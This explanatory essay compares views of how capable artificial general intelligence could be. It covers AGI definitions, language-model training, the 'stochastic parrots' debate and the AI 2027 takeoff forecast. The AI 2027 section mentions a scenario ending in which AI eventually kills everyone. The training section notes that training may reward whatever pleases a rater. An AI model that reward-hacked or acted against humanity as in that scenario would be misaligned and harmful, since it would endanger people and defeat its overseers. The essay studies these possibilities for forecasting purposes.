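# How Capable Could Artificial General Intelligence Be? Substitute for Human Intelligence, Statistical Tool, or Constrained Capability

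## What artificial general intelligence means and three ways to describe it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most or all mental tasks. Researchers disagree about the exact threshold. Mark Gubrud first used the phrase in 1997, for systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can be used in any operation that would otherwise need human intelligence. Shane Legg, unaware of Gubrud's work, coined it again in 2001 for a book by the researcher Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper that Legg co-wrote.

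Forecasts of what AGI could do vary widely, and much of the variation comes from how forecasters describe AGI. Some describe it as a replacement for the human mind, others as a statistical tool that people will always have to steer, and others as a very capable machine that keeps running into limits. To compare these descriptions, it helps to know what the main definitions of AGI require and how developers build these systems.

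### Three definitions

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the most abstract definition in *Universal Intelligence*. They collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and reduced them to the statement that intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their setup, an agent sends actions to an environment, which sends back observations and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

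Their example is a coin game. Each round, the player guesses how many of two tossed 50-cent coins will land heads, and keeps both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head, which wins half the time. If each coin instead lands heads 80% of the time, two heads come up in 64% of rounds and one head in 32%. Intelligence in this sense includes noticing the bias, which lets a player switch to guessing two heads and earn twice as much.

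To get a single score, Legg and Hutter add up the agent's performance over every computable environment:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, and $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Every extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments dominate the sum. The justification for this weighting is Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that principle as a basis for the measure. No program can calculate $K$ exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) concede in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that turning the formula into a usable test is not straightforward. The formula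 also doesn't refer to people, so it defines no "human level" that a forecaster could put a date on.

The 2018 charter of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is much closer to being testable, though it leaves out abilities that nobody pays for. OpenAI's *Our vision for the future of AGI* instead uses "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which mentions neither autonomy nor economically valuable work.

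*Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2023) splits the concept into two scales. Performance is how well a system does a task compared with adults who have the relevant skill. Generality is the range of tasks on which the system reaches a given level of performance.

| Level | Performance required | Example of a narrow system at this level |
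|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person | Simple rule-based programs |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Voice assistants such as Siri |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | The image generator DALL-E 2 |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile | AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures |

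A general system reaches a level only if it performs at that level on most non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023, Morris and colleagues rated ChatGPT and its rivals "Emerging AGI" because they wrote short essays competently but performed worse on most other tasks.

The scheme shows how far apart the definitions are. Morris and colleagues match the charter's threshold to the Exceptional level and Legg's older wording, a machine that can do the mental tasks people typically do, to the Competent level. Two forecasters can therefore both predict "AGI by 2030" while one means a machine that performs as well as the median skilled adult and the other means one that performs as well as the top 1%.

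Morris and colleagues do not list the tasks for their levels or specify what share of them a system must pass. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) adds that there is no set procedure for revising the levels or choosing the tests. The levels also divide generality into only two grades, narrow and general, whereas Kasirzadeh and Gabriel proposed five in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025).

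### How developers train a language model

Most current argument about AGI concerns large language models, which are neural networks (layers of simple arithmetic with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights) that developers first train to predict text. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* describes the basic training step, in which the network receives a passage with the last word missing and assigns a probability to every word that could come next. The training program then compares this prediction with the real word. The penalty is usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the real word, so a probability of 0.25 gives a penalty of about 1.39, while a probability of 0.9 gives only about 0.11. The program then adjusts all the weights slightly to lower the penalty, and repeats the step over trillions of words.

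This is, in a sense, a recipe for autocomplete, but grammar alone will not complete "the boiling point of ethanol is". The easiest way to keep lowering the penalty is to learn regularities in whatever the text is about. Musser reports in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, considers language an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity.

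Developers then train the model further on examples of instructions carried out well. They also use reinforcement learning, which is Legg and Hutter's loop with the language model as the agent. The model makes many attempts at a problem, and a scoring program gives each one a reward. If 4 of 64 attempts at a coding problem pass all the tests, the training program changes the weights to make the steps in those four more likely and the steps in the other sixty less likely. Nobody has to write a correct solution for the model to copy, so reinforcement learning can produce methods that were never in the training text.

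This training depends on how well attempts can be scored. Tasks are called verifiable when a program, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests, can mark millions of attempts quickly, cheaply and with few mistakes. No such program exists for open-ended tasks, such as choosing a research question, where success is a matter of judgment. Developers can ask people or another model for ratings, but human ratings are slow to collect, both kinds contain errors, and training may reward whatever pleases the rater. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks, which is roughly what one would expect if open-ended tasks are scored less reliably.

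The result is jagged capability, which means strength on some tasks and weakness on others that people find no harder. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes users getting a correct answer to one question and a confident but wrong answer to another that looks almost the same. A model can be very good on average and still be hard to rely on, because users cannot tell in advance where it will fail.

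Developers increasingly run models as agents, in a loop where the model acts, receives the result and acts again. The harness is the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory and instructions. It can greatly affect scores on benchmarks, the fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare systems. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) reports OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra results on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar game-like environments without written instructions. The model scored 62.7% with a standard harness and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. Burnell and colleagues favour testing the whole system, including the harness, though they admit that this is a little like deciding that a person has become more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

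### Mechanism, capability and effects

Claims about AGI can concern its mechanism (how a system produces its output), its capability (which tasks it can complete), or its effects (what changes in the world as a result). People often mix these up. Morris and colleagues separate them by defining AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it works. Under their definition, a system that could do a job counts even if law or custom stops anyone from using it.

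The separation matters because people who agree on how language models work can still reach different conclusions about them. Agüera y Arcas accepts that the models are trained to predict the next word and argues that they were already general in 2023. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, start from much the same mechanism and conclude that the models are "increasingly sophisticated statistical approximations" of intelligence. They also grant that models have correctly solved some open problems in mathematics. The disagreement is therefore partly about what models have done, but much of it is about what that record implies for tasks nobody has tried yet.

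Three views cover most of the positions people take.

On the substitute view, AGI can take a person's place in any mental work. Forecasting its effects then means asking what would happen if there were many more researchers or accountants and they worked faster. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, came close to this view in remarks quoted in R&D World's *OpenAI says 70% to AGI*. He predicted that AI would soon handle almost any intellectual task a person does on a computer, though its abilities would remain jagged.

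According to the statistical-tool view, such systems only reproduce patterns in data and need people to supply meaning and judgment. This view combines a claim about how the systems work with a claim about what they can do, and the second does not follow from the first without further argument. For example, knowing that a system "only predicts text" is not enough to determine which tasks it will fail at after training on text prediction and then reinforcement learning.

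The constrained-capability view is that systems will be very capable but have real limits. It has two largely unrelated forms. The first places the limits inside the machine. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault and Griffiths (2026) argue that progress concentrates where training data and ways of measuring success are plentiful and stalls where they are scarce. Their "dark matter" is the set of brain functions that shape behaviour but are hard to infer from behaviour alone, so ordinary training data carries little trace of them. They want researchers to collect the missing data, and if that works, these limits would disappear.

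The other form puts the limits outside the machine. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) distinguish AI methods, the applications built on them and the adoption of those applications. They expect the three to move at different speeds and large economic effects to take decades. Medicine offers an example of a bottleneck, a step that limits the whole process however fast the other steps become. AI may well find candidate drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues treat this bottleneck as the start of the analysis, since regulators could change how trials work. External limits can therefore change too, but that requires institutional reform, not just a better model.

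### Three questions that separate the views

One can test the views against each other by asking whether there are mental tasks such systems cannot do, whether success on some tasks predicts success on others, and whether capability quickly leads to effects in the world.

| View | Tasks it cannot do? | Does success transfer? | Do effects follow quickly? | Resulting forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
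| Substitute | None that last | Yes, broadly | Yes, since copies can start work at once | Fast change across all mental work |
| Statistical tool | Yes, those that need meaning and judgment | Only to cases that resemble the data | Only where people can check the output | Useful tools, with people still doing the work |
| Constrained, limits inside | Yes, until someone removes the limit | In part | In the strong areas only | Uneven progress with possible jumps |
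| Constrained, limits outside | Possibly none | Possibly yes | No | Large effects, spread over decades |

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, argue that nothing is general, including people. Magnus Carlsen, the best human chess player, still loses to ordinary software. The paper also cites the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single learning method is best for every possible problem. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk replied that a brain can in principle learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues answered that real brains never have enough of any of these. They are probably right about that, but the theorem has little bearing on jobs. It covers all possible problems, including ones with no pattern, whereas the work people do has a lot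 of shared structure that one system could exploit.

Our experience with people misleads us most when we judge whether a machine's skill at one task will transfer to others. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, a pattern psychologists call the general factor, *g*. An employer who hires someone with a mathematics degree reasonably assumes that the new employee can also follow a meeting. It is unclear whether a benchmark score supports the same inference about a machine. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in 2019 that benchmarks measure skill, which developers can increase with enough training data without any general reasoning ability. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) sets this argument beside the research on *g*. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard, 2025) traces the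 disagreement over what scores show to researchers' prior beliefs about intelligence. Researchers who think of intelligence as one capacity see steadily rising scores as progress toward AGI, while those who think of it as many separate capacities see a series of improvements at particular tasks.

Even a fully general system would not change a society merely by existing. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* says a technology must also keep improving, spread through the economy and give rise to complementary inventions. The two constrained rows of the table imply different speeds of change. If the binding limit is inside the machine, a better model should change outcomes soon after its release, but if the limit is outside, one model after another can improve while hospitals and courts carry on much as before.

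### Whether the term is fit for forecasting

Some researchers would rather drop the term. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) argues that the shared word creates an illusion of consensus among people who want different things, and that definitions which look technical contain hidden judgments about what is worth doing. *The Myth of AGI* (Hanna and Bender, 2025) calls AGI a vague term that helps technology companies attract money and avoid accountability. Recent usage gives these criticisms some support, since the executives who announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived gave no definition or test.

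Vagueness is a nearly decisive objection to any forecast of the form "AGI by such a year", because common definitions of AGI range from the median skilled adult to the 99th percentile. The objection is much weaker against a forecast that specifies the task, the comparison group and the standard of success. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues themselves call for specific goals in place of the single large goal of AGI.

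The charge about values is harder to answer, because somebody still has to choose which tasks count. Under OpenAI's charter, caring for a sick child clearly counts when a nurse is paid to do it, but not obviously when a parent does it at home. Legg and Hutter's formula doesn't depend on wages, but it gives most of its weight to simple environments, which is also a choice. Forecasters can at least state which tasks their definition counts, so that readers who would have chosen others know how far to trust the result.

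## The stochastic parrots paper: language models as statistical tools

The best-known slogan for the statistical-tool view comes from a 2021 paper that called a large language model a "stochastic parrot". Stochastic means governed by chance, and a parrot repeats speech without knowing what it means. The paper spends only a few paragraphs on the idea because the linguist Emily Bender, who co-wrote it, had argued for the idea at length with Alexander Koller a year earlier.

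In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), Bender and Koller (2020) ask what a system can learn about language from text alone. Researchers had begun to write that the leading models of the time, such as BERT and GPT-2, "understood" sentences. Bender and Koller considered this claim wrong in principle, however large the model.

### Form and meaning

Their argument depends on two definitions. Form is the observable side of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language:

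$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

Here $E$ is the set of expressions and $I$ is the set of communicative intents, the things people use language to convey. Each pair $(e, i)$ in $M$ links an expression to an intent it can evoke, and understanding means getting from $e$ to $i$. For example, someone who hears "Open the window!" does this by working out which window the speaker wants open.

Bender and Koller define a language model as a system that learns only by predicting strings. It receives many examples of $e$ but never an $i$, so they conclude that no amount of text gives it enough information to learn $M$. They compare this to trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more Chinese words.

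The octopus test illustrates the argument with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages over an undersea telegraph cable. An octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can never see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and in time learns to predict B's replies accurately. One day O cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place.

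O handles small talk well, since a reply only has to fit the conversation. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building it and asks for suggestions. O doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to, so it repeats a phrase B often used after similar messages, "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept this. Finally, a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs to know how to make a weapon out of them. Bender and Koller say that O fails here because the task requires connecting words to real objects, as well as reasoning and creative thinking.

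The bear problem would be hard for many people who understand English, so Bender and Koller add two narrower tests. In one, a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, without any record of what the programs do, and must then give the output of a program. In the other, a model trains on English text and a separate set of unlabelled photos, and must then say how many dogs in a picture are jumping. Bender and Koller admit that both tests are ridiculously unfair, but they use them to show that the model fails because of what its training data left out.

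### From "no understanding" to "cannot do it"

None of this establishes which tasks a text predictor will fail at. Bender and Koller grant that O's statistics reflect what A and B meant, and a good enough reflection might support a lot of useful work. To conclude that a system cannot do a task because it does not understand language, they need the further premise that the task cannot be done from the reflection alone.

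They support that premise by arguing that people keep forming new intents about a changing world, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This is the weakest step in the argument, because memorising is not the only alternative to understanding. A chess program is finite, yet it plays well in positions that have never occurred. O might likewise pick up general rules from the messages.

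Bender and Koller committed to some concrete limits. They gave GPT-2 the bear problem, and one of its answers was to punch the bear with a stick and run to the store. They also had it complete "Three plus five equals" five times. It answered seven, six, ten and five, and once produced a story without giving a number. They wrote that this problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM" (language model).

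Elsewhere, Bender and Koller weaken the link between their claim about meaning and what models can do. Some translation systems had begun to learn from separate collections of text in two languages, with no translated examples. Bender and Koller note that if such systems ever matched ordinary translation software, this would seem to contradict their thesis. They suggest that the lesson might instead be that accurate translation does not require understanding. This preserves their claim about meaning, but it has a serious drawback, since anyone could say the same about every further task that a model masters.

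Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) reused the argument in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a paper mostly about other things, including the energy used in training and the prejudices in huge, undocumented collections of web text. Google asked Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, to withdraw the paper or remove Google employees' names from it, and she left the company after the dispute. The paper's famous passage describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" by their probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". On this account, readers supply the coherence because they automatically imagine a speaker with intentions behind fluent text.

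"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021) makes two claims relevant to capability. The first is that language models succeed only at tasks that a system can approach by manipulating linguistic form. This is hard to test because the paper gives no general way to identify those tasks. The second is that language models produce text without a model of the world, which researchers can check by looking inside the network.

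Other people inferred much more. Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, describe a "strong" version that the phrase often stands for, in which co-occurring words and surface syntax explain everything a model does. In *When machines do math*, a column in The Indian Express, a mathematician recalls that when ChatGPT was new, many in the field, probably including the columnist, assumed that language models could retrieve mathematics but never do anything original. Neither Bender paper discusses mathematical research, although a system that cannot add three and five presumably could not do much of it. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a forum post that tries to sort out the different readings, attributes much of the confusion to the lack of a clear definition of the critique.

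### Do models only copy surface patterns?

Interpretability research, which studies what goes on inside a trained network, has tested the claim about world models directly. The cleanest experiment uses the board game Othello. Li and colleagues, whose work *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews, trained a small GPT-style network to predict legal moves from sequences of moves, without ever showing it a board. Researchers then used probes, simple programs designed to read a particular fact from a network's internal activity. According to *From Tokens to States* (2026), the activity encodes the full position, which probes recover with more than 99% accuracy.

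A successful probe shows that the network contains the information, but not that the network uses it. So the researchers also edited the internal board. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the new position, which is hard to reconcile with haphazard stitching.

Othello is an easy case, though, because the list of moves completely determines the position, so an octopus that overheard every move would have all the information needed to draw the board. Ordinary writing about coconuts leaves out far more. The experiment therefore refutes the idea that text prediction can never produce a model of what the text is about, but it leaves open how much about the real world can be worked out from ordinary text. That question has to be answered by experiments, whereas Bender and Koller had hoped to settle it from definitions.

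Results from larger models suggest that models can learn quite a lot from text. Gurnee and Tegmark found that Llama-2, a model from Meta, represents geographic locations and dates in a form that a simple weighted sum can recover. In 2025 Dong and colleagues found that a model's internal state at the prompt already encodes general features of the whole answer. The same year, researchers at Anthropic traced the computations inside its model Claude 3.5 Haiku and found that the model formed internal plans for later output and worked backwards from them. They also found that a faithful description of the mechanism would need an overwhelmingly large diagram, so the inner workings of models remain hard to understand.

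Zimmerman and colleagues instead tested behaviour by describing invented languages to several models. The languages had features that are rare or unknown in real ones, and the models saw no example sentences. Familiar word patterns would often lead to the wrong answer, so a model that got it right had to be using the content of the instructions. They collected 50 outputs per rule from each of five set-ups, including GPT-4o and a version of Llama with no instruction training. For every rule, at least one model clearly followed it, and for most rules, most models did. Some translations exactly matched a complicated answer key. The outputs of the Llama version with no instruction training shifted less than those of the other models.

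The study claims only to show that some abstraction exists, so its models did not need to be the best available. It does not claim that they understand as people do. But the strong parrot hypothesis rules out any abstraction, so a few clear cases are enough to refute it.

These internal models are not always reliable. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) accepts the evidence on board positions and geography but lists failures in multi-step causal reasoning and in tracking a changing situation. Performance can also break down when researchers alter the structure of a problem. Evidence on models' self-knowledge is also mixed. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, describes an experiment in which the researcher Jack Lindsey inserted the representation of a known concept into a model and measured how this affected the model's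 reports about its own state. The models showed some awareness of such changes, but very unreliably.

The evidence supports the view that language models have patchy internal models of the world, which work in some areas and fail in others. It is also consistent with the view of Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus that language models approximate intelligence statistically, since a model of the world learned from data is itself a statistical approximation.

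### Training on more than text

Current systems also violate the argument's opening premise, that training supplies only form. Bender and Koller anticipated this, agreeing that a model might learn meaning from text paired with photos, or from conversations that record whether the listener understood. They also conceded that a learner would have partial access to what Java programs mean if it could interpret unit tests, the small checks programmers write to specify what a piece of code should return for a given input.

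Developers now do something close to this on a large scale. They train models on images as well as text, and they use reinforcement learning to reward models according to what happens when their code runs. This is like giving the octopus photographs of the islands and a workshop for testing catapults. Bender and Koller's argument no longer applies to such a system, though that doesn't show that the system grasps meaning in their sense. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots* reports that Margaret Mitchell, a co-author of the 2021 paper, has since drawn a similar distinction between language models and "AI systems", and says that the latter do not count as stochastic parrots.

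*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026), another reply, grants that models lack human-like understanding but denies that competence requires it. It points out that reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, gain information from their own words, which a parrot cannot do. The paper accepts that these models reason differently from people and may not fully grasp the concepts involved, but it still counts what they do as reasoning. This reply is the most useful one for forecasting because it separates how a model works from what it can do. It also gives a reason to be careful with test scores, since a system that reaches right answers in an unfamiliar way may fail where people don't expect it to.

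### Libraries, markets and bureaucracies

A milder form of the statistical-tool view compares models to institutions rather than parrots. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that large models are a new way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that it is a mistake to think of them as intelligent agents at all. Cosma Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, is blunter on his website, where he calls language models "not so much minds as a new form of information retrieval".

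Language models are compared with libraries and print because they give people access to what others have written, and with markets and bureaucracies because they also transform information. A market price compresses countless facts about supply and demand into one number that buyers can act on without knowing those facts. A census category similarly compresses information about a population. Such summaries are lossy, meaning that they discard detail that can't be recovered from them. Farrell and colleagues regard a language model as a lossy summary of human writing that people can query and rearrange. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier job applicants.

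AI could still have enormous effects if this description is right. Print helped bring about the Enlightenment and the French Revolution, and Farrell and colleagues say that their comparison implies a larger potential impact for AI. They also allow that some future artificial system could perceive the world, revise its beliefs and set its own goals, as brains do. They deny that adding data and computing power to current designs will produce such a system.

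Language models learn to reproduce the probabilities of text on average, so they should do best in common situations and worst in rare or new ones. But as summaries of nearly everything written, they may contain links between distant fields that no single reader could notice. Farrell and colleagues therefore expect models to speed up science if people find imaginative ways to use them, perhaps by having models with different perspectives debate one another.

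The expectation that language models would do poorly on new problems has held up badly in mathematics, where, for example, an OpenAI model refuted an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Reinforcement learning probably explains much of this success, since the argument from average text does not apply to methods that a model found by trial and error. Farrell and colleagues discuss reinforcement learning mainly as people rating outputs. Their expectation remains plausible for open-ended work. A defender could also call the Erdős result one of those hidden links between fields, but then the framework would fit success and failure equally well and predict very little about discovery.

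Viewing language models as statistical tools is more informative about their social effects. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 Knight First Amendment Institute essay by Farrell and Shalizi, shows that summaries benefit some people and harm others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, standard grades let traders buy grain without inspecting every load. Grain elevator owners learned to mix good grain with poor until the blend just qualified for a better grade, and the farmers who had sold them the grain lost out. Farrell and Shalizi expect language models to cause similar struggles over whose circumstances the summary captures. People whose situations are rare in the training text are likely to get worse service, possibly with no sign that anything is wrong. Farrell and colleagues add that power will shift toward those who can fully deploy the models, and that writers and publishers will fight the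 models' owners over who profits. Societies developed libel law, peer review and deposit insurance to contain such problems with earlier technologies, but only after sustained effort.

The same essay disputes the forecast that AGI will replace government officials. It quotes someone close to DOGE, the cost-cutting project associated with Elon Musk, as saying that dismissing large numbers of expert staff would not harm American national security because AGI would arrive in 2026. The remark used the substitute view to justify firing people. Farrell and Shalizi object that officials constantly weigh goals that share no common scale. The Work Projects Administration, a US jobs agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and giving the unemployed immediate help, and no optimisation method determines the right balance. That is true, but human officials manage imperfectly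 without such a method, and perhaps a model could too. The better objection is that such choices are political, and someone with the authority to make them has to answer for the result.

### Failed predictions and claims about something else

Bender and Koller's claim about arithmetic failed almost at once. GPT-3, a pure text predictor that OpenAI released the same year, could add two-digit numbers after a few worked examples in the prompt. Their catapult example has failed too. They had written that a network's internal representations could not be meanings, partly because they were insufficient for building a coconut catapult correctly. The blogger segyges, in *Polly Wants a Better Argument*, replies that some models trained only on text can explain how to build a catapult and can do many tasks of similar difficulty. Explaining is easier than building, and a text-only model still could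 not pick a coconut out of a pile, but A, with the bear approaching, asked only for instructions. The 2021 claim that there is no model of the world behind the text does not hold as a general statement, and neither does the inference that language models could not produce original mathematics.

The photo test has not failed in the same way. Models can now answer questions about pictures, but developers trained them on pictures paired with text, which Bender and Koller said models would need.

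In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), an interview from November, Bender still says that people imagine a mind behind the text where none exists, and that the machine remixes text. She also wants people to be able to answer "not true" when companies say that a machine can do their jobs. The claims about minds and jobs are separate, since whether there is a mind behind the text may have no bearing on whether an accounting firm needs fewer accountants. A model's performance could refute only the claim about jobs.

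Fenoglio argues that when people converse with a model, only the people can judge an answer correct, make commitments and bear responsibility. A model might draft a flawless contract, but the contract binds the person who signs it. Fenoglio says that this holds at any level of capability, and that more powerful models only worsen the consequences of forgetting it. He leaves open whether future institutions could give an artificial system such standing. His view is compatible with a machine that outperforms people at every mental task, so it gives no reason to predict that AGI will fail to arrive or will disappoint.

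Much of the 2021 paper's argument does not depend on models being bad at their tasks, including its objections to the energy used in training and to the prejudices that models absorb from web text. Bender and colleagues recount the case of a Palestinian man whom Israeli police arrested after Facebook's software translated his "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew. Better software would make that mistake less often. But it would also write more fluently, so readers would have less reason to suspect the remaining mistakes, and there would still be no speaker accountable for the words.

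## The AI 2027 scenario: AI as a replacement for human researchers

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known forecast built on the substitute view, is a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, that automates its own research and ends up with machines far more capable than people. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher whose 2021 forecast of AI progress had held up fairly well, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text to make it more fun to read. The group ran about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people before publishing the scenario on April 3, 2025. It has two endings, one in which companies race ahead and AI eventually kills everyone, and another in which they slow down.

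Even the early agents in the story "function more like employees", taking instructions over Slack and making large code changes on their own. Forecasters call the finished version a "drop-in remote worker", a phrase that Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, popularised in 2024. A company could take on such a system as it would a remote employee, by giving it an account, software and assignments. It could do this without redesigning the job, so forecasters can treat each copy as an extra worker. *AI 2027* applies the idea first to the people who build AI, because systems that replaced them could build better systems, a loop that researchers call recursive self-improvement.

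### Four milestones

In Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, Alexander says many readers missed the research supplements, which turn the scenario from a "cool story" into a contribution to the debate. In the most relevant supplement, *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) suppose that a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027 and estimate how quickly three further milestones would follow.

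| Milestone | What the system can do | Research multiplier | Time to the next milestone with human researchers only | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | The coding part of AI research, as well as the best human coder but faster and cheaper | 5 | 4 years | March 2027 (assumed) |
| Superhuman AI researcher | The whole job of the best human AI researcher, faster and cheaper | 25 | 19 years | July 2027 |
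| Superintelligent AI researcher | AI research, far better than any person | 250 | 95 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | Every mental task, far better than any person | 2,000 | | April 2028 |

The research multiplier is how many times faster AI software improves with AI help than without it. To date each step, Kokotajlo and Lifland guess how long it would take people alone and divide by the multiplier, which rises along the way. They guess that people would need 19 years to get from a superhuman AI researcher to a superintelligent one. That becomes nine months at a multiplier of 25 and less than one month at 250. The simulation raises the multiplier gradually from 25 to 250 and gives about four months. The medians in the table add up to roughly 118 years of human research, completed in about a year.

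The ranges around these medians are very wide. The 80% range for the last human-only step runs from 2.4 years to a million years, and the range for superintelligence runs from June 2027 to after 2100. Kokotajlo and Lifland also give a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder will already be a superhuman researcher, in which case the first step takes no time. They say the forecast relies on intuition because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively.

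### What a multiplier does to a year of progress

With a multiplier of 2, a year of software progress takes six months. With a multiplier of 5, it takes about ten weeks, and with 25, about two weeks.

Those figures are already based on the assumption that computing power hardly grows, which is part of how Kokotajlo and Lifland define the multiplier. This assumption matters when estimating the multiplier for a given workforce. If every researcher works 30 times faster but the company has no more chips, each has only a thirtieth of the computing power per hour of work, and experiments become a bottleneck. Six AI safety researchers told Kokotajlo and Lifland that with a tenth of their computing power they would work at about 60% of their normal pace. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40% for leading AI companies, whose research needs more computing power, and extrapolated to 22% for a thirtyfold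 cut. Thirty times 22% is about 7, so staff who work 30 times faster produce progress only about 7 times faster.

*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simpler rule. If labour and experiments matter about equally, the speed-up in software progress is the square root of the speed-up in labour. The table applies both rules to a year of software progress, using the 40% figure for the survey rule.

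| How much faster staff work | Experiments speed up too | Computing power fixed, survey rule | Computing power fixed, square-root rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 7.9 months | 8.5 months |
| 5 times | 2.4 months | 4.6 months | 5.4 months |
| 25 times | 0.5 months | 1.7 months | 2.4 months |

The limit on experiments therefore slows research more as staff get faster. With the limit, the year's research takes about a third longer when staff work twice as fast, but three to five times longer when they work 25 times as fast.

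The multiplier also excludes progress from larger training runs, which need more chips and not just better ideas. Kokotajlo and Lifland attribute about half of current AI progress to these runs, so a high software multiplier speeds up overall progress only about half as much.

### Thirty copies of everyone

A human expert takes decades to train, but a company can run as many copies of a trained model as its chips allow. Kokotajlo and Lifland's definitions of a superhuman coder and a superhuman researcher require that the company can use 5% of its computing power to run 30 times as many agents as it has human researchers, each working 30 times faster than its best person. Kokotajlo and Lifland expected OpenBrain to have the equivalent of 10 million Nvidia H100 chips in 2027. That would run about 200,000 copies, which they equate with 50,000 agents working at 30 times human speed.

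Thirty times the staff at 30 times the speed is nominally 900 times the labour, but the multiplier for this workforce is only 25. The extra speed contributes the factor of 7 worked out above. Having 30 times as many workers contributes only another factor of 3, because some work can't be finished sooner by adding people. Raising every worker to the level of the best researcher contributes a factor of 2.5. Kokotajlo and Lifland then cut the product roughly in half, to 26, because copies of one system share its blind spots.

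A more direct survey, of five current or former employees of leading AI companies, gave 24 after adjustments. The agreement between the two estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because both include the same factor of 2.5, which comes from a survey of eight friends. A third calculation multiplied several separate speed-ups and gave 417. Kokotajlo and Lifland set it aside because it "feels too high". They were probably right, but their decision shows how much the forecast depends on judgment about which numbers to believe.

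### Later, then sooner

Although the scenario puts superhuman coders in March 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note that 2027 had been their most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. Their forecasts have since moved in both directions. In December 2025, the *AI Futures Model*, from the Kokotajlo-led AI Futures Project, put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the original model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reported Kokotajlo's new estimate as "around 2030", with superintelligence in 2034.

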